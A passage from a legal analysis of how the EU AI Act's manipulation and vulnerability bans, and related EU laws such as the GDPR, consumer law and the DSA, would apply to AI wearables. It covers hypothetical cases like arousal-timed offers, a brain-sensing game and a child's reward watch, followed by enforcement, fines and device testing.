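The evidence for condition 3 would probably be weak. Pupils widen in dim light as well as with excitement, so the glasses might often misjudge her state. In the earlier example, where the sensor was right 60% of the time, better timing raised the share of accepted offers from 5% to 5.2%. If the timing put nobody off, 50 out of every 52 people who accepted an offer would have done so anyway. The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and this one is slight. The Commission also notes that a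 system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't explain which side that would help.

The harm is even smaller. If the woman sees 300 offers a year, an increase of 0.2 percentage points adds an average of 0.6 purchases, or €18. Even if the timing worked ten times as well, she would spend only €180 more. Offers spoken through earbuds might be harder to ignore, but they would have to be far more effective to cause significant harm by selling meals and clothes.

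The ban therefore almost certainly does not apply, although the Commission would probably call the technique manipulation. In cases like this one, the ban depends more on the product than on the sales technique. If the glasses used the same sensors, timing and secrecy to offer ruinous loans or high-risk investments, the harm could easily be large enough for the ban to apply, though an authority would still have to show that the timing impaired people's decisions. In another of its examples, the Commission considers a chatbot likely to break the ban if it uses hidden images and sounds in adverts to push people into seriously harmful financial decisions.

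### The Commission's brain-sensing game

In the Commission's example of a brain-sensing game, AI covertly trains players to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details, through their brain signals. The Commission does not explain how the training would work.

One possibility is a puzzle that flashes digits while the player looks for the one that opens a door. The software rewards strong brain responses with easier levels. Over several weeks, the player unknowingly learns to concentrate on numbers that mean something to her, including her bank PIN. The software then uses her responses to guess the PIN.

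The game is an AI system if a trained model interprets the brain signals or adapts the puzzles. Its technique is subliminal under the broad definition, because the player sees the digits but does not know what the game is training her to do. If the digits flashed too quickly for her to notice, the technique would also be subliminal under the narrow definition.

Condition 3 requires the system to change a person's decision. In this version of the game, the player concentrates on her PIN, which she would presumably have refused to do if she had known why. Concentrating on a PIN is a small mental act, but the game has changed her behaviour, and the harm follows from that change.

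The case is much weaker if the game only records her responses. It might show the logos of ten banks in the background and infer which one she uses, while she plays exactly as she would have anyway. The harm would then come from the inference, not from anything the game made her do. The Commission might reply that she would not have put on the headset had she known, but that argument could apply to almost any secret data collection, so accepting it would mean that condition 3 excludes very little.

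Significant harm is plausible even if the headset is inaccurate. Suppose it identifies each digit of a four-digit PIN correctly 40% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and its errors are independent. It would get all four digits right for 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of players, which is about 26,000 PINs among a million players. Criminals would still need the players' cards or account details, but large-scale losses would be foreseeable if the game also collected those. Disclosing intimate information could also cause serious psychological harm.

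The Commission would probably apply the ban to any version of the game that was likely to cause significant harm. A court should agree if the game trained players to reveal the information, but it would have good reason to disagree if the headset only recorded their reactions without changing what they did. The guidelines also mention "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware" without explaining how they would meet the ban's conditions. The ban might not cover brain spyware that only collects information, for the same reason, and dream-hacking would presumably have to affect a decision the person made after waking up.

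### A child's watch with unpredictable rewards

An eight-year-old boy has a watch with a virtual pet. Whenever he checks it, there is a one in ten chance that the pet has found a badge. A trained model uses his pulse, his movements and the time of day to predict when he is losing interest, and then raises the chance to one in two. He starts checking the watch in bed and sleeps two hours less each night.

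Random rewards make it harder to stop checking than regular ones do. If every tenth check earned a badge, the boy would know after each badge that the next nine checks would bring nothing, so he would have a natural time to stop. With a one in ten chance each time, he would receive the same number of badges on average, but every check would be equally likely to earn one. The chance of getting no badge in 20 checks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so long runs without a badge would be fairly common. The model makes stopping even harder by improving the odds just as he is about to give up.

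The watch's software is an AI system because it uses a trained model. An authority would probably rely on the vulnerability ban rather than the manipulation ban, because the watch exploits the wearer's age.

One of the Commission's examples of exploiting a vulnerability is a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. It exploits their limited self-control, desire for instant gratification and difficulty understanding long-term consequences. The watch does the same. An authority would not need to prove that the watch used body data, but the pulse readings could help show that the system acted when the boy was most likely to stop.

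The watch distorts his behaviour if he would otherwise have gone to sleep. The ban has no exception for parental consent.

Two hours of lost sleep every night for months could be significant harm for a child. In its example of an addictive game, the Commission lists lack of sleep, problems with concentration and poor school performance among the possible effects. When the harm is uncertain, the Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children and other vulnerable groups, because a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for them.

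The company could argue that it was only trying to make an enjoyable product. The Commission accepts that companies may try to keep children engaged if they respect the children's autonomy and safety and do not cause significant harm. The company might also blame the boy's tiredness on school or television. Sleep records from the watches could help rebut this claim if they showed that many children slept less after the rewards began, or on nights when rewards were available.

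The vulnerability ban would probably apply. The result would change if the watch stopped giving rewards after 20 minutes a day and always before bedtime. The watch might still exploit the boy's lack of self-control, but serious harm would be much less likely. If the wearer were an adult outside the protected groups, an authority would have to rely on the manipulation ban and prove that the rewards had impaired the wearer's ability to make an informed decision. That would be difficult if the company had openly explained the odds and how they changed.

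### The cases compared

The outcome depends on significant harm in three of the five cases and on material distortion in the other two. It never depends on the type of technique. The manipulation ban's condition on techniques is relevant to four of the cases and is probably met in all four, including the one that the ban almost certainly does not cover.

| Case | 1. AI system on the market | 2. Banned technique or exploitation | 3. Material distortion | 4. Significant harm | Likely result | Deciding condition | Change that would reverse the result |
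|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running coach | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Banned | Harm | The app shows warnings at once and stops encouraging runs |
| Calming pulse | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, if the pulse prolongs betting | Banned if records show longer betting | Distortion | A randomised test finds no effect on betting |
| Offers timed to arousal | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No | Not banned | Harm | The glasses offer ruinous loans or high-risk investments |
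| Brain-sensing game | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it trains the player | Plausible | Probably banned | Distortion | The headset only records reactions |
| Child's watch | Yes | Yes, exploits the child's age | Probably | Probably | Banned under the vulnerability ban | Harm | Rewards stop after 20 minutes a day and before bedtime |

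## Which other EU laws cover what the ban leaves out?

The manipulation ban did not cover the smart glasses that timed offers to a woman's arousal, because she lost too little money. Suppose a smart ring does much the same with mood. Its software infers from a woman's pulse and sleep when she feels low, and its phone app then shows her an offer from the manufacturer's own shop. She once accepted a notice saying that the company uses her data to "personalise" its service, but nobody has told her that her mood determines when the offers arrive. Over a year, she spends about €30 on things she would not otherwise have bought. If 100,000 customers do the same, the company makes €3 million in extra sales.

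Five other EU laws might apply to the ring, and they differ in what someone has to prove.

| Law | Main point to prove | Who enforces it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company used personal data unfairly, for an incompatible purpose or without a legal basis | Data protection authorities, courts | Orders to stop, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compensation |
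| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision | Consumer authorities, courts | Orders, fines, compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates its users | National coordinators, or the European Commission for the largest platforms | Orders, fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, compensation |
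| General Product Safety Regulation | The product poses more than a minimal risk to health or safety | Market surveillance authorities | Warnings, withdrawal, or a recall with a repair, replacement or refund |
| Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer intends a medical purpose but has not met the rules | Medical device authorities | Restrictions, withdrawal or recall |

### Health data and consent

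A company breaches the GDPR as soon as it uses the data unlawfully, so an authority does not have to show that the offers changed anyone's behaviour or cost anyone money. The company must be able to show that it complied.

The rules are strictest for health data, which the GDPR defines as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. The company could reasonably argue that one label recording a low mood on a Tuesday evening is not health data. That argument is much weaker for a year of labels, which might trace the course of a depression. The pulse and sleep records behind the labels may also be health data, because the GDPR's preamble includes a person's "physiological or biomedical state" in the term.

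The Court of Justice reads these categories broadly. In August 2022, it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. In October 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, it held that an online order for a non-prescription medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. In July 2023, in a case about Facebook, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. If a wearable's mood detector is unreliable, material distortion is therefore harder to prove under the manipulation ban, but the GDPR's protection is no weaker.

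To use health data for sales, the company would realistically need explicit consent. The wearer must agree by a clear statement to a specific purpose, have a real choice, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. A notice about "personalising" the service falls well short of this. If the readings were not health data, the company would still need a legal basis for using them. In the Facebook case, the Court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to personalise adverts from their data without their consent, and this reasoning applies at least as strongly to someone who has paid for a ring.

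Valid consent to sleep tracking would not cover the offers either. The GDPR allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and prohibits later uses incompatible with those purposes. Using someone's sleep record to find the best moment to sell her a scented candle looks incompatible with the purpose of helping her sleep.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be used fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this rules out uses that are unjustifiably detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats manipulative "dark patterns" as a breach. The Board is mainly concerned with designs that push people into giving up their privacy, so its position fits a misleading consent screen better than an offer of candles. But secretly using someone's mood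 to sell to them is still an unexpected use of their data.

The ring's software also profiles the wearer. The GDPR gives her an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, but she is unlikely to use it if she does not know the profiling is happening. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, but this probably does not help her because the restriction covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

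She can also claim compensation. In May 2023, the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove damage as well as a breach, but that non-material damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. To recover her €30, she, unlike the authority, would have to show that the timing caused the purchases, which is as hard here as under the manipulation ban.

### Decisions about wearables and emotions

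Data protection authorities have dealt with wearables and emotional data for more than a decade, and the results give some idea of what a complaint about the ring could achieve.

In November 2015, before the GDPR applied, the Dutch authority found that Nike's running app processed health data without properly informing its users, so they could not give valid explicit consent. Running records kept over time, combined with details such as height, could reveal something about a runner's health. Nike changed the app. In March 2016, the same authority objected to two employers collecting data from activity trackers their staff wore. It considered that employees could not consent freely because they depended on their employer. Both companies stopped collecting the data.

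Regulators issued fines in later cases. In the 2022 case about emotions in recorded calls, Hungary's authority also fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (well over half a million euros). The bank had used the software to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. In April 2025, Italy's authority fined the developer of Replika, a chatbot sold as an emotional companion, €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks.

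None of these cases concerned offers timed to a mood, but the Budapest Bank case comes closest because the bank inferred an emotion and then used it for commercial purposes. The authority did not need to show that any customer had lost money.

Merger control produced a more specific restriction. In December 2020, the European Commission approved Google's takeover of Fitbit on the condition that Google not use the health and wellness data of Fitbit users in the European Economic Area for Google Ads. The condition lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more. It closely matches the problem here, but it does not apply to the maker of the ring.

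### Unfair selling without a harm threshold

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can cover very small losses, including a loss of €30. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and the mistake cost him less than €20. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person.

An authority could argue that the company misled consumers by not telling them that the app chooses moments when they feel low, which they needed to know to make an informed decision. It could also argue that the company acted aggressively. One factor in the directive's test for aggressive selling is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Grief would probably be grave enough, but an ordinary bad evening might not be.

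The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive describes a case very similar to that of the ring. A trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, and uses this information to show the teenager emotion-based adverts at a particular time. The Commission says this could breach the directive, though the case would be less certain if the target were an adult.

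The authority must still show that the practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, and after *Compass Banca* it needs evidence about the particular setting. Mood-based timing might have only a slight effect on sales. But the Court of Justice also counts decisions made before a purchase, such as entering a shop, and by the same reasoning opening the ring's online shop should count. People open offers far more often than they buy, so an experiment could detect a change in how often they open them with fewer participants.

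Hardly anyone would go to court over €30. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions in the EU for breaches of the directive, and a claim for €3 million might be worth the expense. They would still have to persuade a court to estimate how many of the purchases the timing caused. The manufacturer's location would make little difference to whether the directive applies. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission's proposal to replace the directive, explains that the existing rules already bind traders outside the EU that target consumers there.

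### A narrow rule for platforms

Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. An online platform stores information from its users and makes it available to the public, as a marketplace or social network does. The ring's app is not an online platform if it sells only the manufacturer's own goods. If it hosted offers from outside sellers, Article 25 would apply unless the company was small enough to be exempt.

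Even then, Article 25 would probably not apply, because it excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Mood-timed offers use personal data to sell things to consumers, so they are likely to fall under both. The exclusion prevents overlapping rules, but it leaves few wearable practices for Article 25 to cover.

The Digital Services Act has been enforced in a case that did not involve body data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because the blue tick that users could buy misled others about whether an account was genuine.

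Article 26(3) of the DSA would be more useful if the ring's app were a marketplace. It prohibits platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data, even with the user's consent. The case would then depend mostly on whether the ring's readings are health data.

### When a device is unsafe or becomes medical

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, protects people's health and safety but not their money. Its preamble uses the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social wellbeing. Authorities must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". This description fits software that learns when to send messages.

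A few unwanted candles do not make the ring unsafe. The result might change if its software learned to prolong low moods because they were profitable. The regulation applies much more clearly to the running coach that delayed warnings of illness and the child's watch that disrupted sleep, because both pose health risks. An authority could recall either product without proving that the product had used a manipulative technique.

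A wearable can be recalled because of its software alone. In 2019, Iceland reported the ENOX Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch, to the EU's rapid alert system because a stranger could use security flaws to contact or locate the child. The authorities ordered a recall under the Radio Equipment Directive. The danger came from poor security rather than any attempt to influence the child.

The Medical Device Regulation applies to products that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, as shown by their labels, instructions and advertising. Software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease is a medical device, while software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not. The Court of Justice applied the same principle under earlier law in a 2012 case about a system that recorded brain activity. It held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if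 the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

The ring therefore remains a wellness product if the company advertises it as a way to "understand your moods". If the company says that it detects depression, the ring becomes a medical device. An independent body would then normally have to assess it before sale, and the company would need clinical evidence that its software worked. But the regulation does not prohibit selling candles to patients, so it would mainly affect the accuracy of the mood label, not how the company used it.

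The regulation covers some devices that have no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain by passing electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull. A headband that did this to improve its wearer's concentration would have to meet the regulation's requirements, but one that only recorded brain activity would not.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU, and add rules on manipulative and addictive design. Parliament and the member states had not taken positions by 12 November, when *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) analysed the proposal. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

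Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader and, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, would close the gap left by Article 25's exclusions. The ring's app would be covered, though a court would have to decide whether "operating" an interface manipulatively includes sending an honest message at a carefully chosen moment. A faint vibration from the ring is a harder case because it may not be part of an online interface.

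Article 12 would stop all traders, not just platforms, from targeting adverts by profiling people with sensitive data. An authority would have to prove that the ring's readings were health data, but no longer that the offers were likely to change anyone's decision. A company might respond by deleting the pulse records and keeping only a momentary "receptiveness" score.

The proposal omits the one rule that would have covered the ring without any argument about health data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it. When the Commission consulted the public in July 2025, its concerns included adverts that exploit "negative mental states", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*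 also lists emotional distress among the vulnerabilities the Commission had in mind.

Other provisions would help less directly. Article 13 restricts personalised prices for children and vulnerable consumers, but the ring's prices are the same for everyone. The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also cover people in circumstances serious enough to impair their judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. They also note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a consumer decision. This would make it easier to act against a wearable that takes up its owner's time without selling her anything.

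Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including streaks and some interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. The running coach could therefore keep its streaks if users could disable them, but its delayed health warnings might still be manipulative under Article 10.

The European Commission would also gain the power to investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It has no such power under the present directive, which takes effect through 27 sets of national rules.

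### What the GDPR amendments would change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They are part of the same simplification programme as the 2026 amendments to the AI Act but are a separate law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They must settle a final text with Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores them on privacy.

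The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal for a company only if that company could realistically identify the person. This would not have affected the ring's manufacturer, which has its customers' accounts. But the GDPR might not have applied at all to an advertising company that received mood readings labelled with random codes.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). That would preserve more protection for body data, but it would not settle every case, because the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal for every company that receives them.

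The member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. *AI*, by the campaign group noyb, says that their text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The danger is that the ring's manufacturer could more easily train its mood model on customers' readings. The Commission's version includes an exemption for sensitive data in AI training, but it is meant for data that remain after a developer has tried to keep them out, so a manufacturer that deliberately trains on pulse readings would struggle to use it. Easier training would also not make it fair to use the finished model to sell things to people when they feel low, and the amendments add no new rules on manipulative design.

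### New rules or better enforcement?

Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies argued in the public consultation that the EU already has the laws it needs (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). The trade association CCIA Europe warns that several authorities would supervise similar practices under different laws (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). It also fears that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could cover useful reminders, such as prompts to turn on extra login security.

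The ring gives this argument some support. Its manufacturer has probably already breached the GDPR, and quite possibly consumer law. If authorities do not pursue the company under those laws, a third prohibition might also go unused.

Supporters of new rules reply that broad principles are slow and expensive to enforce. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive designs, but points out that they have spread anyway because regulators must make a complex assessment in each case. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern in 97% of the most popular websites and apps, and regards the scope of both the DSA and the AI Act as too limited. The Commission estimates that its proposal could prevent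 €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, though this includes the value of lost time.

A specific rule would make breaches easier to prove for devices that measure the body. For example, a ban on using inferred moods to target adverts would require evidence only of the targeting, not of its effect on an average wearer.

The advertising industry's main objection is about privacy. Its trade body, IAB Europe, argues that companies would have to collect sensitive data to find out who was in a negative mental state, which they could not lawfully do without explicit consent. It says the rule would therefore amount to a ban on personalised advertising. Peters makes a similar point about the wider definition of vulnerable consumers. The objection has some merit for an ordinary online shop that does not know its customers' moods, but it does not apply to the ring, whose manufacturer has already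 inferred the mood and would only have to stop using it for sales. Under the proposed rules on adverts and prices, traders would also not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

Critics on the other side think the proposal still leaves too much to consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Commission rejected switching off attention-maximising features by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among people who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. An off switch would be especially weak protection for the ring's wearer, who would have to find it, understand what it did and use it, perhaps on an evening when the software predicted she would be least able to resist.

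## Who can enforce the ban against a device maker?

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce most of the AI Act, including the manipulation ban. The European Commission's AI Office takes their place for some systems built on general-purpose AI models. Courts can also apply the ban, for example when a consumer organisation sues a manufacturer.

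The ban took effect before the powers to enforce it. Under Article 113, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025, and most of the chapter on market surveillance since 2 August 2026. For the first six months, a company that broke the ban risked no fine under the Act, although the European Commission considered that people could already ask national courts to stop a prohibited practice. For the following year, member states could impose fines but could not use the Act's procedure for investigating a product. Since companies cannot normally be punished for conduct that carried no penalty at the time, a manufacturer that stopped manipulating its customers in July 2025 probably cannot be fined under the Act.

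### From a complaint to a recall

Suppose the gambler with the calming wristband notices it taps his wrist only when he is about to stop betting. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. He does not have to prove he lost money, and a consumer group could complain even if none of its members had worn the wristband.

The right to complain under the AI Act is fairly weak. The authority that receives a complaint must take it into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the person complaining to a decision or set a deadline for one. By contrast, someone who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

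If the authority takes up the case, it follows the procedure set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*:

1. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that the wristband presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then checks whether the wristband complies with the Act.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. The company has at most 15 working days to do so. Before the order, it normally has at least ten working days to respond.
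3. If the breach extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The company must correct the product everywhere it has sold it in the EU.
4. If the company does not act, the authority restricts or stops sales itself, or orders a recall, and notifies the Commission and the other states.
5. The other authorities and the Commission then have 30 days to object, compared with three months for most other breaches. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must also restrict the product.
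6. If somebody objects, the Commission settles the dispute under Article 81. It has 60 days from the notification, compared with six months for other breaches. Its decision determines whether all states must act or the first state must lift its measure.

For a wristband, the correction could be a software update that turns off the taps. The authority could still fine the company for what it had done before the update.

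The first step is harder when the harm is financial, because Article 79 mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. The authority could point to the effect of gambling on mental health. It could also argue that a breach of Article 5 always puts fundamental rights at risk, since the European Commission says the banned practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights".

The short deadlines apply only after the authority has found a breach. The investigation before that has no time limit and is likely to be the slowest part of a case about hidden influence.

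### A national authority or the AI Office?

In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to give the AI Office exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

National authorities supervise a watch manufacturer that builds its health coach on another company's language model. If the manufacturer uses its own model, as Google does for its Health Coach, the AI Office could supervise the coach instead.

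But AI systems "related to" products covered by any of the EU product laws in Annex I are an exception. That annex includes the Radio Equipment Directive, and almost every smartwatch, ring or headband with Bluetooth is radio equipment. It therefore seems that national authorities would enforce the ban for most AI in wearables.

The words "related to" are vague. A phone is also radio equipment, so if every app on a phone counted as related to the phone, the AI Office would lose most of the consumer chatbots it was meant to supervise. A more sensible reading would limit the exception to software that is part of a device or that the company supplies as one of the device's functions. A coach built into a watch would then fall to a national authority, and a general chatbot that can read the watch's data would fall to the AI Office. It would still be unclear who supervises a manufacturer's phone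 app that works both with its watch and without it.

An app store may be a very large online platform, but an app does not become part of that platform just because people download it from the store. Otherwise, the AI Office would supervise nearly every app sold for a wearable.

It can also be unclear which authority is responsible within a country. Law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that the bodies that already supervise products listed in Annex I should also supervise any AI in them. But Article 74(3) gives those bodies this role only for high-risk systems. An ordinary AI running coach would more naturally fall under the general AI authority that the country has named.

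A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company and describe the facts and the suspected breach. It goes through the country's single point of contact, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

The AI Office can also act on complaints from the public or on its own initiative. It can inspect and seal business premises, order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data, and impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate. It must present its preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the Act.

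The AI Office can also end a case by making a company's promises legally binding. The manufacturer might promise never to use stress readings in connection with betting. This could protect wearers quickly, but the AI Office would not decide whether the manufacturer had breached the ban, so other companies would learn little about what "subliminal" or "significant harm" means.

### Manufacturers outside the EU

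The AI Act also binds manufacturers outside the EU, but an authority may struggle to find a company it can act against. It can address Article 79 orders to any "operator", a term that includes importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The Act's detailed duties for importers cover only high-risk systems, but an authority can still order an importer to stop selling a wristband that is not high-risk.

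Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also requires certain products, including radio equipment, to have a responsible company in the EU. This may be the manufacturer, an importer, an authorised representative or, if there is none of these, the warehouse company that packs and ships the product. The responsible company must cooperate with authorities and keep the declaration that the product meets EU rules. Customs officers can stop shipments.

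These measures work better on hardware than on software. An importer can withdraw wristbands from sale, but it cannot change the software on those already sold. If the manufacturer refuses to change it, the authority may have to order a recall or turn to whoever distributes the app.

The AI Act does not mention app stores. A store that supplies an app to customers could count as a distributor, but it might argue that it only hosts apps for their developers. When a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work, Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities order online services to remove content or restrict access to it. Removing an app prevents new downloads but usually leaves existing copies working.

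A fine is hard to collect from a company with no money or property in the EU. Such a company may worry more about losing access to European customers. European manufacturers are still allowed to sell products abroad that they cannot sell in the EU, as the digital rights network EDRi and its partners complain in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

### How large can the fine be?

Under Article 99(3), the maximum fine for breaking the manipulation ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the maximum is whichever amount is lower.

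| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €5 million | €350,000 | €350,000 |
| Medium-sized company | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Company that has just outgrown the SME definition | €60 million | €4.2 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €500 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Very large company | €50 billion | €3.5 billion | €3.5 billion |

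A manufacturer that outgrows the SME definition faces a much higher maximum fine. For a company with a turnover of €60 million, the €35 million maximum is 58% of a year's sales. The 2026 amendments introduced a more lenient rule for "small mid-caps", which EDRi describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. But the rule applies only to the lower tiers of fines, not to breaches of Article 5. Law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) omits this restriction, so a manufacturer relying on it could badly underestimate its risk.

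The amendments are less clear about fines imposed by the AI Office. They apply the Act's full scale of fines, including the 7% maximum for violating Article 5, but then assign "infringement of any applicable provision" to the 3% tier. A company might argue that the 3% tier therefore covers Article 5. The argument is weak, because the 7% maximum would then serve no purpose in the AI Office's cases.

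Most fines should be well below the maximum. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and what the company gained. They must also consider fines other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. States can also provide for warnings and other non-financial measures.

Even the maximum fine might be too low to deter a company from using a very profitable technique. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion earned an extra €30 million a year from the taps for three years, it would gain €90 million and risk a fine of at most €70 million. A recall and compensation claims could still make the technique unprofitable.

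### What records can an authority demand?

Regulation 2019/1020 gives authorities powers over AI systems of any risk level. They can demand the documents, data and access to a device's embedded software that they need to assess compliance. They can inspect premises without warning, buy devices under a false identity and reverse-engineer them.

The AI Act gives them more to work with when a system is high-risk.

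| Evidence | High-risk system | Other system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider must write it and keep it up to date | Whatever the provider has written |
| Logs | The system must be able to record events automatically | Whatever the system happens to record |
| Training and test data | Full access where relevant and necessary | Access under the general powers |
| Source code | Access on a reasoned request, if other checks are not enough | Access to embedded software where necessary |

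The duties to write documentation and enable logging begin only in December 2027 for emotion recognition systems. Until then, an authority investigating a mood-sensing headband may have no better records than one investigating a simple AI running coach.

An authority can demand only records that exist. If a watch does all its processing on the wrist and deletes its readings every night, the manufacturer may be unable to say what the watch had measured when it sent an offer. The AI Office can order a company to retain data from then on. The AI Act does not expressly give national authorities an equivalent power, so they may have to rely on national law.

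Companies keep other useful records for business reasons. The wristband manufacturer's contract with the betting company would show whether the manufacturer earned more when people bet for longer. The instructions for training the model would show what it was rewarded for, and A/B test results might show whether the taps worked. Wearers can also use data protection law to request their own readings and pass them on to the authority.

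An authority first has to know that a product deserves attention. Wearables outside the high-risk categories do not have to appear in the EU's database of AI systems. A company that decides its system is exempt despite having a use on the high-risk list must still register it, but EDRi points out that since the 2026 amendments the company no longer has to state its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. For most wearables, authorities may therefore first learn of a problem from a complaint, a news report or a whistleblower.

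### Testing a device that adapts to its wearer

An authority could test the wristband without access to the company's records. Suppose it buys 80 wristbands and creates 80 betting accounts with the same age, settings and history. A program places identical bets on every account. A flickering light in front of each optical sensor imitates a heartbeat, and a circuit supplies the matching skin conductance. Forty wristbands receive signals recorded from a person when tense, and the other 40 receive signals recorded from the same person when calm.

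The taps might begin on 28 of the "tense" wristbands and 12 of the "calm" ones. If the signals made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Because everything else was the same, the authority could conclude that the body signals affected when the taps began.

A new account may not behave like an old one, though. If the software needs two months to learn when someone is likely to stop betting, a one-day test will miss the technique. The authority could replay several weeks of recorded data, or borrow wristbands from people who have complained and compare them with new ones. It does not have to understand each wearer's model, because the company has presumably given all the models the same goal and the same set of possible actions. These may be better evidence than any individual model.

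Replaying a recording also leaves out the body's response to the device. If the taps calm a real gambler, his pulse slows and the software responds to the change, but a recorded pulse stays the same whatever the wristband does. The test is therefore good at showing what triggers the first taps, but the authority would need volunteers to see how the system behaves over a whole evening.

Software updates also complicate enforcement, because a manufacturer can remove a feature overnight, perhaps as soon as it hears of a complaint. An authority that buys devices early can keep some offline to preserve the old version, and it can ask for the manufacturer's release history. For cases handled by the AI Office, the five-year limit for imposing a fine begins only when a continuing breach ends, so a quick update does not end the case.

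Companies also often release a new feature to a small share of customers first. If 5% of wristbands have the tapping feature, the chance that an authority finds at least one among 20 randomly bought devices is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 60 devices, the chance rises to about 95%. It would be simpler to ask the company which customers received the feature, if the authority already suspects it exists.

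Software may behave differently if it detects a test. Eighty identical accounts opened on the same morning would look suspicious, so the authority would have to vary details that don't affect the test and spread out its purchases.

These tests can provide strong evidence of the technique, but they cannot show that the taps changed anyone's decision. An authority would need other evidence, such as the company's own experiments, to meet the ban's standard for causation.

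### Whistleblowers and collective actions

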